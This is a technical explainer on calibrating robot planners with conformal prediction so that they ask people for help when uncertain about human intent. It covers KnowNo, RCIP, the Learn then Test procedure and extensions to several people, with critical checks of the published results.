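# Planning a robot's actions around several people, or around people who do not cooperate

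## Why a robot has to guess what people intend

A robot that works near people has to choose its actions while they choose theirs, and it rarely knows their plans in advance. This is true of a delivery robot in a corridor, a car at a junction and an arm that sorts objects beside a person. Engineers usually give the robot a predictor, often a neural network trained on recordings of people, and a planner that picks an action to suit the prediction. The hard part is deciding what the robot should do when the prediction is doubtful. In one fairly recent approach, the robot acts alone when the prediction is clear and asks a person when it is not. The threshold for asking is set from recorded data so that mistakes stay below a rate the user has picked.

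Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) built a small simulated test of this in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*. Two cars start at opposite ends of an arena 16 metres long and 9 metres wide, and each has to reach the other end. Five parallel hallways, each 1 metre wide, connect the two halves. Each car is half a metre wide with a safety radius of another half metre, so two cars cannot share a hallway. A simulated person drives one of the cars, picking a hallway at random at the start without telling the robot which.

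If the robot car heads into the same hallway as the other car, they collide or block each other. Before the other car moves, the robot has a one in five chance of guessing its hallway. The robot can guess more accurately as it watches the other car turn and approach, but it also has fewer options left, and braking or taking a detour takes time and energy.

The person's choice of hallway is an *intent*, the hidden goal or choice that shapes what the person does next. An intent is less specific than a path. Two drivers who both want the third hallway will steer a little differently, but the difference hardly matters for the robot's planning. An intent can also change during an encounter. In a household simulation by the same team, the person picks a new object to fetch every 100 time steps.

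The robot can keep a *prediction set*, meaning all the hallways it still treats as possible, rather than commit to the most likely one. If one hallway remains, the robot plans for it and drives. If two remain and they require different manoeuvres, it asks the person. It could instead look for a single plan that is safe whichever hallway the person takes, but Lidard and colleagues point out that such plans become overly cautious when people might do several different things. If all five hallways are still possible, the only such plan may be to wait.

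### What a confidence score is worth

To build the set, the robot needs a measure of how plausible each hallway is. Most predictors supply one. The network computes a raw score for each hallway, and a function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The final numbers are positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities, but the calculation doesn't ensure that they match how often the predictor is right.

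For example, if the five hallways have raw scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, softmax gives the first a confidence of 56%. If all the raw scores are first divided by 2, a common adjustment called temperature scaling, that confidence falls to 37%, even though the ranking and the evidence are the same. When training goes well, it does push the confidences towards real frequencies. But the network may have overfitted its training data, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, and the people in the robot's building may not behave like the people in the recordings. Lidard and colleagues call their own predictor's scores "heuristic" and "uncalibrated".

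In the hallway test, a robot that always acted on its first guess succeeded in 59% of runs, so the first guess was often not good enough. The success rate alone does not show that the predictor's confidences were wrong, because a predictor that reported 59% confidence and was right 59% of the time would be well calibrated.

Better evidence comes from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, who had language models choose a robot's next step from options lettered A to E. GPT-3.5 was biased towards D and E and against A and B, so its confidence in an option depended partly on the option's letter. The team also tried taking the confidences of another model, PaLM-2L, at face value, adding options to a set from most to least confident until their confidences summed to the target of 85%. Over 200 simulated trials for each of three kinds of ambiguous instruction, these sets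 did not consistently hit the target, and they missed by more when the instructions were more ambiguous. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models' confidences may be more or less accurate. The method that follows does not depend on their accuracy.

### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction replaces trust in the confidence score with a record of how wrong the predictor has been. Suppose a predictor estimates where a person will stand one second from now, and an engineer has 19 recorded encounters in which a camera caught the person's real position. The error in each encounter is the distance between the two positions. In centimetres, sorted, the errors might be:

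4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 34, 39, 46, 71

The user accepts a 10% risk of a miss, so the threshold is the 18th smallest error, 46 centimetres. In the next encounter, the robot stays out of the prediction set, which is a circle of that radius around the predicted position.

The 18th error is used because it gives the 10% risk that the user accepted. If nothing sets the new encounter apart from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when sorted in with the 19 old errors. The person ends up outside the circle only if the new error takes the 19th or 20th place, which has a chance of 2 in 20. Ties can only lower that chance, because a new error of exactly 46 centimetres still leaves the person inside the circle.

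In general, with *n* past errors and a risk level α, the threshold is the error at position

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. The "+ 1" makes room for the new case, and it matters when data are scarce. With 20 past errors the 18th looks like the natural 90% mark, yet it would cover the next case with a probability of only 18/21, about 86%. The formula gives the 19th. With 8 past errors it gives the 9th, which does not exist, and the only set that keeps the promise is one that contains every possibility.

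Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the guarantee holds for any predictor and any distribution of data, even when the predictor is very bad and the sample is small. The engineer must take the past errors from a *calibration set* of encounters not used in training, because a network tends to make smaller errors on data it was trained on. Each complete encounter, or *scenario*, counts as one case, however many predictions the robot makes during it.

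Hallways are labels, so the usual error score is not a distance but one minus the confidence that the predictor gave to the hallway the person took. If the 18th smallest of 19 such scores is 0.70, the robot keeps every hallway with a confidence of at least 0.30. When the predictor gives one hallway 0.81, another 0.10 and the rest even less, only the first stays in the set, and the robot drives. If the top two hallways instead get 0.45 and 0.33, both stay, and the robot asks.

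When the right answer is in the set, the robot acts on it if it is the only member, and otherwise asks the person to pick it out. The robot therefore chooses wrongly only in the event of *miscoverage*, when the right answer lies outside the set, and the threshold keeps the probability of miscoverage below the risk level. Ren and colleagues prove this for their robot, provided the human's help is accurate.

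The guarantee still holds with a poor predictor, but the robot has to ask the user more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 on kitchen tasks, the plans still met the 85% target, but the robot needed help in 86% of trials instead of 67%. If the scores were pure noise, the set of candidate answers would have to be large enough to include the right one by chance.

### What the guarantee assumes and averages over

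The counting argument assumed that "nothing sets the new encounter apart". The formal version of this assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration scenarios and the new scenario does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are scenarios drawn at random from a finite log without replacement, although those are not independent, since each draw changes what is left. Exchangeability is thus a weaker condition than independence, but it is still easy to violate, for example by calibrating on weekday office staff and deploying on a Saturday full of visitors. People who change their habits because the robot is there cause a similar problem that is harder to solve.

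Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average, and it averages over two things.

The coverage guarantee is an average over new scenarios, so it can hold overall even if the predictor always fails for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Prediction sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B have 90% coverage. For a robot, group B might be people in wheelchairs, whose movements the predictor has hardly seen. The robot could fail every one of them while its overall error rate stayed at the level the user chose. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data, but an engineer can calibrate separately for groups named in advance, given enough data on each.

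The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, but the robot uses only the one that the engineer did collect. The true coverage varies between sets, following a Beta distribution with parameters *n* + 1 − *l* and *l*, where *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. For the example of 19 errors, this is Beta(18, 2), so about 42% of calibration sets yield a threshold that covers fewer than 90% of future scenarios, and about 8% yield one that covers fewer than 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that coverage typically falls between 88% and 92% with 1,000 scenarios, and they suggest using roughly 1,000 for most purposes.

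A robotics team may not have 1,000 labelled encounters. Ren and colleagues used 400 and tightened the threshold until the promised success rate held for 99% of the calibration sets they could have drawn. The remaining 1% is the *calibration failure probability*, δ. This kind of guarantee therefore has two numbers, the error rate the user accepts and the chance that an unrepresentative calibration set makes the actual error rate higher.

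### From plans to intents

In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues described the version of this statistical method that uses a separate calibration set, and a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues set out the mathematical framework. Roboticists had already applied the method to fault detection and trajectory prediction when Ren and colleagues, at Princeton and Google DeepMind, used it in 2023 to decide when a robot should ask for help. They called their system KnowNo, for "know when you don't know".

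KnowNo starts from a spoken or written instruction. Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four candidate next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence, and the calibrated threshold removes those with low confidence. If one step is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose from the remaining steps. In tests, KnowNo reduced human help by 10 to 24% compared with the alternatives tested.

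KnowNo's uncertainty is about which plan, written as a sentence, describes the robot's right next step. This suits a robot that waits for instructions. In the hallways, the person drives without giving any, and the robot's best move depends on the person's unstated choice. Free-form plans also have practical faults. When Lidard and colleagues had GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, write plans for sorting a carrot into one of five bins, some plans were too ambiguous to execute and others mentioned objects that did not exist.

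Lidard and colleagues presented their own method, Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2024. It treats the person's intent as the source of uncertainty. The robot scores a fixed list of intents, keeps those above a threshold, and works out its best action for each. It asks the person only if those actions differ. A short workshop version of the paper applies this to the carrot example, with three bins for vegetables, toys and orange things. Two bins score 0.37 and 0.45, above the threshold of 0.34, and the third scores 0.18. The robot asks because the two remaining bins call for different actions.

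### Four assumptions

Lidard and colleagues acknowledge that RCIP's guarantee covers an idealized kind of encounter. The first limitation they list is that the guarantee no longer holds if the robot's controller fails to carry out the right action, and the rest concern people.

The robot deals with one person, and that section lists situations with "more than one human" as future work. With a second human driver in the arena, the robot would have to weigh twenty-five pairs of hallways instead of five hallways, and decide which driver to ask.

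That person is cooperative. The team assume that human and robot "act in good faith", and they leave scenes in which "some humans are non-cooperative" for later work. The proof needs this assumption because it relies on the person revealing their true intent when the robot asks. If a driver answers "the second hallway" and then takes the fourth, the proof no longer holds, however good the calibration was.

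The method "fundamentally assumes that the human's intent is drawn from a finite set", and the engineer has to write that set down beforehand. If a driver stops halfway to take a phone call, or turns back, the prediction set cannot include that intent at any threshold, because the engineer did not list it.

The intent must also be "verbalizable or clarifiable", in the paper's words, so that when the robot asks about it, the person can give an answer the robot can act on. A driver who has not yet decided what to do, or who does not hear the question, cannot give one.

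## Calibrating the planner for one cooperative person

Calibrating RCIP means choosing a confidence threshold and a temperature, which together determine how uncertain the robot must be before it asks a question.

### From scores to an action

RCIP allows the person to switch between the listed intents during an encounter, with a probability that can depend on where the person and the robot are. At regular intervals, the predictor converts the history of positions or camera images into a confidence for each intent. In Lidard and colleagues' hallway test, an encounter lasts 200 time steps and the predictor runs every 20 steps, ten times in all.

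Planning is easier because the planner treats the intent as known. For each intent on the list, it looks for the action with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy a constraint tied to that intent. For example, if the driver wants the third hallway, the robot car must stay out of it. The calibration does not depend on how the planner finds the action. The team trained a policy by reinforcement learning for the cars, used a shortest-path algorithm for a household robot, and wrote fixed pick-and-place routines for robot arms.

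RCIP adds up the scores of intents that call for the same action. In one illustration, a language model scores five answers to the question of where a soft toy belongs. "With the vegetables" gets 0.01, "with the produce" 0.05, "with the toys" 0.35, "with the orange items" 0.56, and "an option not listed here" 0.03. The vegetables and the produce are in the same bin, so that bin gets 0.06.

With a threshold of 0.30, the robot would ask about the toy bin and the orange bin. With 0.40, it would use the orange bin without asking. With 0.60, no option would remain, so the robot would stop and the task would count as a failure. When the robot asks, it gives the person a numbered list of intents and carries out the action that fits the answer.

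Lidard and colleagues write the merging rule in two slightly different ways. For a single decision, they keep an action only if at least one of its intents passes the threshold alone. In the proof for longer encounters, they keep an action if the sum of its intents' scores passes the threshold. Suppose three objects in a kitchen score 0.2 each and the threshold is 0.3. The rule in the proof keeps "Go to the kitchen" because its total is 0.6, but the single-decision rule drops it. An engineer who wants the multi-step guarantee should sum the scores before applying the threshold, both in calibration and in use.

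### Why the temperature matters

KnowNo calibrates only a threshold. RCIP also tunes the predictor's temperature, because the temperature affects how often the robot has to ask for help at a given error rate.

In one hallway encounter, the predictor cannot distinguish between the five hallways and gives each a confidence of 20%. In another, the raw scores are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, as in the earlier softmax example, so the confidences are about 56%, 21%, and 8% for each of the other three, and the driver takes the hallway with the highest score. To keep the true hallway in the set in both encounters, the threshold can be no higher than 20%. But at 20%, the set in the second encounter still contains two hallways, so the robot asks an unnecessary question.

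Dividing the raw scores by 0.5 before the softmax sharpens the second prediction to 84%, 11%, and 2% for each of the other three hallways. The uninformed prediction stays at 20% for each hallway because equal scores remain equal. With the same threshold of 20%, the robot now asks only in the encounter with the uninformed prediction, so it asks half as often and still misses nothing.

Lidard and colleagues make this point with a toy example, but the better setting in it has a threshold of 0.35, and all three intents in one scenario score 0.33. The prediction set for that scenario is therefore empty, which is a failure under their own rule, not a success without help. They also use "temperature" in an unusual way. In the sorting tasks they multiply the scores by it, while the usual definition divides by it, so a higher temperature sharpens their predictions instead of flattening them.

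### Testing a setting before trusting it

Lidard and colleagues try 2,000 thresholds between 0 and 1 with each of five temperatures between 0.001 and 10, which makes 10,000 pairs. An engineer can replay the 400 calibration scenarios with each pair and count the errors. With so many pairs, some whose true error rate is above 15% will, by luck, produce errors in fewer than 15% of the scenarios. If the risk level is 15%, a measured error rate below 15% is therefore not enough to accept a pair.

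RCIP handles this with a procedure from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each pair, the engineer starts with the hypothesis that the pair's true risk exceeds α. The engineer then computes a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of seeing so few errors if that hypothesis were true, and accepts the pair only if the p-value is at most δ.

For *n* scenarios, of which a share *R* had an error, the p-value is the smaller of two terms:

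exp(−*n* · *h*(min(*R*, α), α))  and  *e* · P(*B* ≤ *nR*)

Here *h*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), which is zero when the rates *a* and *b* are equal and grows as they move apart. *B* is the number of errors in *n* independent trials that each fail with probability α, and *e* is about 2.718. The exponential term comes from an inequality by Hoeffding and the binomial term from one by Bentkus.

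In the hallway test, *n* is 400, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.01. A pair whose true risk was exactly 15% would produce 60 errors on average. With 39 errors, *R* is 0.0975, *h* is about 0.0121, and the Hoeffding term is exp(−4.84), or 0.008, which is below δ. With 40 errors, the term is 0.013, which is above δ. So on the Hoeffding term alone, a pair passes only if the robot errs in at most 39 of the 400 scenarios.

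The Bentkus term allows slightly more errors. If the true risk is 15%, the probability of 41 or fewer errors is about 0.35%, and multiplying by *e* gives 0.95%, just under the limit. Taking the smaller of the two terms therefore raises the allowance to 41. When an error either happens or doesn't, as with miscoverage, the engineer can drop the factor *e* and use the binomial probability directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this in one of their examples, and here it would allow 43 errors.

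Even 43 errors is only 10.75% of the scenarios. Because the calibration set is small, the engineer has to see an error rate more than four points below 15% to be 99% sure that the true rate is under 15%. With 4,000 scenarios, the Hoeffding term would allow 532 errors, or 13.3%.

Anyone who programs the p-value should take the formula from *Learn then Test* rather than from the RCIP paper. In the Hoeffding term, Lidard and colleagues print the maximum of *R* and α where *Learn then Test* has the minimum. This is probably a misprint, but copying it would be dangerous. A pair that failed in 100 of the 400 scenarios would get a p-value of about one in a million, and the program would certify it as safe.

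#### Searching without using up the error budget

The test limits the chance of wrongly accepting any one pair to 1%, but the engineer has 10,000 pairs to test. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. Each pair would then need a p-value of at most one in a million, and the Hoeffding term would allow only 26 errors.

Thresholds have a natural order, however, which RCIP uses. At a threshold of zero, every action stays in the set, so the set always includes the right one. As the threshold rises, the sets shrink and errors increase. The engineer tests the thresholds in that order, accepts each one that passes, and stops at the first failure. The engineer can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ, whether there are 2,000 thresholds or one.

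This holds only if the engineer fixes the order before looking at the calibration data and follows the stopping rule. The final formula in the RCIP paper omits that rule and collects every pair with a small enough p-value, so here too the original is safer to follow.

Five temperatures give five such sequences. If the engineer starts a search at the bottom of each, δ is split evenly among the five starting points, so each gets 0.002 and the Hoeffding allowance falls from 39 errors to 36. With 20 starting points, the example number Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest, the allowance is 34.

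Because the guarantee covers all the accepted pairs at once, the engineer can choose the pair with which the robot asked for help least often in the same 400 scenarios, without needing new data. Lidard and colleagues also want users to be able to choose among the accepted pairs themselves, for instance by picking one that leads to more questions but fewer errors.

If no pair passes, the procedure returns an empty list. The engineer must then improve the predictor, collect more data or accept more risk.

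### Encounters with several decisions

A robot in a hallway predicts the driver's intent ten times. These predictions are not independent, because the robot's actions and any answer from the person change what the robot sees at the next prediction. Lidard and colleagues therefore follow KnowNo and treat the whole encounter as one data point.

The score for an encounter is the lowest confidence the predictor gave to the right action at any step. If the confidences were 0.90, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.95, the encounter scores 0.35. A threshold of 0.30 would have kept the right action in the set at every step, but a threshold of 0.40 would have excluded it at the third.

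In use, the robot cannot compute this minimum because the later steps have not happened yet. It can instead apply the same threshold at each step and end up with the set that the whole-encounter calculation would have given, because the lowest of several numbers is above the threshold exactly when all of them are. The 15% limit then applies to encounters in which the right action drops out of the set even once, which is much stricter than a limit of 15% per decision. In the hallways, single steps succeeded 98% of the time and whole encounters 86%.

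Each step in the calibration recordings must follow from correct actions at the earlier steps, so the engineer has to give the robot the person's true intent while recording. The recordings then show what the robot would observe if it had made no mistakes so far.

### Limiting questions as well as errors

A robot can avoid almost all errors by asking for help all the time, but few people would put up with it. RCIP lets the user set a second limit, on the help rate. The engineer computes one p-value for errors and one for questions, and accepts a parameter pair only if the larger p-value is at most δ. For a help limit of 30%, with 400 scenarios and a single starting point, the Hoeffding term would be low enough if the robot asked for help in at most 92 scenarios, or 23%.

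Lowering the threshold reduces errors but increases the number of questions, so the two limits conflict. A search that starts at a threshold of zero immediately fails the help limit, so the engineer needs higher starting points and has to divide δ among them. Sometimes no threshold satisfies both limits. When Lidard and colleagues tightened the limits in the hallway test, the number of valid pairs fell to zero.

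Both limits then hold as stated for a single decision, but the help limit gets weaker in a longer encounter. Suppose the robot picks the wrong hallway at its third prediction. The cars are now in positions that do not appear in the calibration recordings, because the robot in those recordings had always acted correctly up to that point. Nobody knows how often the robot will ask for help after that.

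The team handle this by assuming the worst. An encounter can go off course only if the right action drops out of the set, and that happens in at most α₁ of encounters. In the others, the help rate (or any other risk *k* that the engineer calibrated) stays below its own limit αₖ. The overall rate is therefore at most

α₁ + αₖ

With a 15% error limit and a 30% help limit, the robot might ask for help in up to 45% of encounters. To promise an overall limit of 30%, the engineer has to calibrate the help rate at 15%. With the Hoeffding term included, that allows questions in at most 39 of the 400 scenarios. The engineer cannot promise 15% or less, because the allowance for errors is already 15%. The error limit does not change, since an encounter with a wrong action already counts as a failure.

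### What the proof needs from the person

Lidard and colleagues "fix a policy for the human and the robot", which is necessary to define a distribution of scenarios. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The driver may react to the robot car, for instance by slowing down when it comes close, but the way the driver reacts must not change after calibration. If drivers learn that this car asks questions and begin to wait for one before they turn, the recordings no longer represent their behavior. The robot's policy must also stay the same, so an engineer who retrains the planner has to calibrate again.

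The p-values require scenarios that are independent draws from one distribution, so exchangeability is not enough. Forty recordings of each of ten colleagues are not 400 independent draws of a person, so they contain much less information about any strangers the robot later meets than recordings of 400 independently drawn people would.

The proof depends on truthful answers because the team "assume that the robot cannot take a suboptimal action if it asks for help". If the robot asks one question in 27% of encounters and 10% of the answers are wrong, up to 2.7% of encounters may go wrong beyond those the calibration allows for.

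### Four experiments

Lidard and colleagues tested RCIP in two simulations and on two sets of real robot arms. In each test, they used 400 calibration scenarios and a δ of 0.01. They accepted 15% miscoverage in the simulations and 25% on the arms.

In the hallway simulation, the team trained the predictor on 10,000 random scenarios. They trained the driving policies of the robot and the simulated person together, with a reward for the progress of both cars.

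The household simulation uses Habitat 3.0, a simulator with realistic indoor scenes. A simulated person walks from object to object, and a four-legged Spot robot has to find the person and reach the same objects while staying at least a metre away from the person. Each scene contains 5 to 10 objects, which are the person's possible intents. The robot makes six predictions per encounter, one for each object the person picks.

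In the one-armed sorting task, a person starts filling three bins by some principle, such as fruit, cookware or red things, and the robot arm has to sort eight more objects the same way. The intent is the bin the person has in mind, and GPT-4V scores the bins from photographs.

In the two-armed task, the robot takes an object from a person and puts it in one of five bins, some of which may hold the same kind of thing. The team drew the person's instruction at random from a list that includes "sort the object" and "put it in the bin closest to me". An intent is any non-empty combination of acceptable bins, so there are 31 possible intents. GPT-4V scores a shortlist of them.

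Lidard and colleagues compared RCIP with KnowNo, which they gave the same list of intents, and with three simpler robots. "Simple Set" builds its sets from uncalibrated confidences. "Entropy Set" acts on its first guess if the scores are concentrated enough, and otherwise asks for help. "No Help" always acts on its first guess. The table gives the success rate and the help rate per encounter, in per cent.

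| Method | Hallways | Household | One-armed sorting | Two-armed sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCIP | 86 / 27 | 86 / 0 | 76 / 87 | 75 / 85 |
| KnowNo | 87 / 58 | 88 / 58 | 75 / 98 | 75 / 93 |
| Simple Set | 86 / 54 | 86 / 56 | 76 / 100 | 75 / 95 |
| Entropy Set | 61 / 3 | 79 / 38 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 88 |
| No Help | 59 / 0 | 61 / 0 | 58 / 0 | 40 / 0 |

In the hallways, RCIP succeeded about as often as KnowNo while asking less than half as many questions. Lidard and colleagues report that RCIP reduced help by 8 to 58% across the four tasks. That range matches the table only if it means percentage points and the comparison is with KnowNo, where help fell from 93% to 85% in the two-armed task and from 58% to 0% in the household task. The comparison with Entropy Set is more mixed. In the two-armed task, the robot using Entropy Set asked for help in 88% of encounters, three points more than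 RCIP, but succeeded in 94%, nineteen points more. Entropy Set has no guarantee, but a user might well prefer it.

The savings were small in both sorting tasks because GPT-4V rarely assigned high confidence to any answer. The team used the April 2024 version, so these two columns are now mainly of historical interest. They also tested the two-armed task on a physical robot in 30 scenarios, where RCIP placed the object correctly in 67% and KnowNo in 60%, a difference of two runs.

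#### Numbers that need a second look

A pair with the 86% success rate reported in the hallways would probably fail the calibration test for a target of 85%. The test accepts a pair only if it erred in at most 41 of 400 scenarios, or about 10%, and a pair with a true error rate of 14% would do that well less than 2% of the time. Similarly, in the sorting task, where the limit is 25%, the Hoeffding term allows 74 errors, or 18.5%, but RCIP's success rates of 75% and 76% imply error rates of at least 24%. Lidard and colleagues say that they held miscoverage equal across RCIP, KnowNo and Simple Set in order to compare the other measures, so the table probably shows settings matched for coverage, not settings that passed the test. If so, the table fairly compares how much help each method needs, but a robot certified for 85% success would have to succeed in about 90% of encounters and would ask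 for help more often than the table suggests.

A reported "success" may also not mean that the robot took the right action. The two-armed task has only one decision, and RCIP asked in 85% of encounters. It could have acted wrongly without asking in at most 15%, yet 25% failed, so at least 10% of encounters failed even though the robot asked. The proof rules this out. The most likely explanation is that the team counted an encounter as a success when the right action was in the prediction set, whatever the person then answered. The shortlist may also have left out the person's true intent.

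The household result is the hardest to explain. RCIP reached 86% with a help rate of zero, while the robot that always acted on its first guess reached 61%. If two robots use the same predictor and neither asks for help, both should act on the same guess and do equally well. Rounding cannot explain the 25-point gap, since a help rate that rounds to zero is below half a per cent.

Lidard and colleagues attribute the drop in help to temperature scaling and the merging of intents, which together can change which action ranks first. Suppose one object in a closet has a raw score of 2 and two objects in the kitchen have 1.5 each. At the ordinary temperature, the kitchen ranks first with 55% of the total probability. If the scores are four times as large, the closet ranks first with 79%. RCIP could therefore have found a temperature at which the first guess was right more often. It is unclear whether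 this is enough to produce 25 points, because Lidard and colleagues report no test of the first guess at the tuned temperature.

The same puzzle appears in the hallway tests, which the team repeated with better predictors. With the second predictor, the robot that never asked succeeded in 68% of encounters, while RCIP succeeded in 87% and asked in only 4%. Asking can account for at most 4 points of that 19-point difference, so something else must account for the other 15. With the third predictor, both robots always succeeded and RCIP never asked.

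In the one-armed task, RCIP asked for help in 87% of encounters but at 93% of steps. The share of encounters cannot be lower than the share of steps if an encounter counts as soon as the robot asks once. An engineer reproducing these results should define both rates before starting, and should run the "No Help" robot at every temperature that RCIP is allowed to use.

None of the experiments seriously tests the assumptions about people. The drivers and the household occupant are simulated, so they keep the same policy throughout, and when the robot asks, the simulation supplies the true intent. The hallway driver also learned to drive alongside the robot for a shared reward. The sorting tasks involve a real person at the table, but Lidard and colleagues do not report recruiting participants, and they chose the instructions and the person's position in the two-armed task at random. The four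 tests were not designed to measure how people answer a robot that interrupts them or whether they behave differently afterwards.

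## Modelling several people and deciding whom to ask

Suppose three people on foot replace the other car in the hallway test. Each person walks towards the robot's end of the arena through one of the five hallways. People can share a hallway, but the robot needs one to itself.

The robot now has to consider *joint intents*, each of which assigns one of the five hallways to each person. Three people have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint intents, and six people have 15,625. The 10,000 scenarios that Lidard and colleagues used to train their hallway predictor would contain about 80 examples of each joint intent for three people, but fewer than one for six people.

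### Merging joint intents into actions

The robot only needs to know which hallway it should take, not where everyone else is going. Suppose it starts opposite the third hallway and prefers the hallways in the order third, second, fourth, first, fifth. Its best action is to take the hallway it most prefers among those that nobody else is using.

The 125 joint intents call for only four different actions. The robot takes the third hallway in the 64 cases where it is free, and the second in the 37 where the third is blocked but the second is free. It takes the fourth in 18 cases and the first in the remaining 6. It never needs the fifth, because three people can block at most three hallways.

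RCIP adds up the scores of intents that lead to the same action, which matters much more when there are several people. Suppose the predictor gives each person a 5% chance of taking the third hallway and splits the rest evenly among the other four. If the three people choose independently, no joint intent has a probability above 1.4%. But the 64 joint intents that leave the third hallway free add up to 86%, while those that lead the robot to take the second hallway add up to only 8%. The robot can therefore drive through the third hallway without knowing where any of the three people will go.

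Only the merging rule from RCIP's multi-step proof allows this. Under the single-decision rule, no joint intent would pass the 0.30 threshold by itself, so the robot would stop and fail the task even though it had a good plan.

### Predicting people separately or together

The 86% came from predicting each person separately and multiplying the results. Multiplying is correct if learning one person's hallway would not change the robot's predictions for the others, given everything it has already observed. Three strangers who arrive at different times and keep well apart roughly meet this condition.

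Three friends who walk together don't choose their hallways independently. Suppose they are equally likely to take any of five hallways but never split up. Only five joint intents are then possible, each with a probability of 20%. Separate predictions would give each of those five only 0.8% and put the other 96% on the friends splitting up. This error affects the robot's decision, because the third hallway is free with a probability of 80%, while the separate predictions imply 51%.

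When people give way to each other, they make different choices. If two people reach a narrow doorway together, either may go first, but the other will then wait. If a robot predicts each person separately, giving each a 50% chance of going first, it will calculate a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait. In reality, both outcomes are rare and brief. A robot that planned to go through while both people waited would rarely get the chance.

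An engineer can often avoid predicting everyone jointly by first dividing the people into groups. Friends who walk together can count as one unit with one intent. If each person has five possible intents, this reduces the joint intents of three friends and a stranger from 625 to 25. People who are about to meet need a joint prediction, but the robot can multiply the probabilities of groups that don't affect each other.

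A wrong division does not necessarily break the guarantee if the engineer calibrates on scenes that include everyone. It usually makes the robot ask more questions, as a weak predictor of one person does.

### Three ways to calibrate for three people

The engineer also has to decide what the 15% error limit applies to. If the robot misjudges even one of the three people, it may drive into an occupied hallway. The limit should therefore apply to the share of scenes in which the robot misses at least one person's true intent.

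The simplest method is to calibrate the robot on single people at 85% coverage and use the same threshold for everyone. In a scene with three people, if the errors are independent, all three prediction sets contain the truth only 0.85³ = 61% of the time. Without independence, coverage of the whole scene could range from 55%, if no two sets ever miss the truth in the same scene, to 85%, if all three always miss it together.

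Splitting the error limit among the people restores the guarantee. With three people, each gets an error limit of 5% and a calibration failure probability of a third of a per cent. The chance that at least one of three things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the overall limits are 15% and 1% however the errors are related. But the test becomes very strict. On the Hoeffding term, the robot may miss each person in at most 7 of 400 scenarios, compared with 39 when there is only one person. With six people, it may miss each person only once. With nine, a predictor that made no errors in 400 scenarios would still fail.

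A better method extends the rule that Lidard and colleagues use for time steps, which scores an encounter by its least confident step. An engineer can score a scene by its least confident person in the same way:

scene score = the lowest confidence given to any person's true intent at any time step

If the lowest confidences for three people are 0.72, 0.64 and 0.35, the scene scores 0.35.

The original argument also applies to several people, with thirty confidences per scene (three people at ten steps) instead of ten. The robot can apply one threshold to each person at each step and combine the remaining hallways into joint intents. If these include the true joint intent, the corresponding actions include the right one. This extension is derived from the published rule, and Lidard and colleagues neither state nor test it.

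| Calibration method | Errors allowed in 400 scenarios | Chance that all three sets are right |
|---|---|---|
| One-person threshold used for everyone | 39 for one person | 61% if errors are independent, 55% at worst |
| α and δ split three ways | 7 for each person | At least 85% |
| Least confident person | 39 scenes in total | At least 85% |

Allowing errors in 39 scenes is more lenient than allowing 7 errors for each of three people. If errors are independent and equally common for everyone, 39 bad scenes correspond to about 13 misses per person, nearly twice the 7 allowed by the split. The advantage is larger when the robot tends to misread whole groups, because three misses in one scene count as one error.

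#### Scenes with different numbers of people

Scoring a scene by its least confident person works only if the calibration scenes have the same mix of group sizes as the scenes the robot will face. Adding a person can lower a scene's score but never raise it, so a threshold calibrated on scenes from quiet mornings will be too high for a crowded lunchtime.

Even with the right mix, the guarantee is an average over group sizes. Suppose 80% of scenes contain one person, 20% contain three, and the errors are independent. A threshold with an overall error rate of 15% would fail in about 11% of the one-person scenes and 30% of the three-person scenes. If every scene during the lunch hour has three people, the robot's error rate in that hour will be about twice what the user agreed to.

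The engineer can fix this by calibrating separately for each group size, but each size then needs its own few hundred scenarios. A scene with three people counts as one scenario, so 400 such scenes don't provide 1,200 independent recordings.

### How the number of questions grows

In the hallway test, the robot asked one person for help in 27% of encounters. If it independently had the same chance of needing to ask each of three people, it would ask at least one question in 61% of scenes (1 − 0.73³). With five people, it would do so in 79%. To keep the overall help rate at 27% with three people, the robot could ask each of them in only about 10% of scenes.

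The real figure could be higher or lower. To get all three people right in 85% of scenes, the robot needs a prediction set for each person that is right about 95% of the time, so the sets are larger than in the one-person test and the robot has more to ask about. But merging removes many questions because the robot's action often doesn't depend on the answer. If the robot is unsure about a group of friends, one question may also resolve all its doubts.

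The help rate also does not show how many questions the robot asks. At 27% per person, three people receive an average of 0.81 questions per scene. An engineer should report this average alongside the share of scenes with at least one question, since one brief question is much less of a burden than three.

### When every path looks blocked

Larger prediction sets can leave the robot unable to move, which is worse than making it ask more questions. Suppose there are five hallways and three people, and each person's prediction set contains two hallways: the first and second for one person, the third and fourth for another, and the fifth and first for the last. Together, the sets cover every hallway. Three people can occupy at most three hallways, so at least two will be free, but the robot can't tell which. If it has to avoid every hallway that anyone might take, it can't move.

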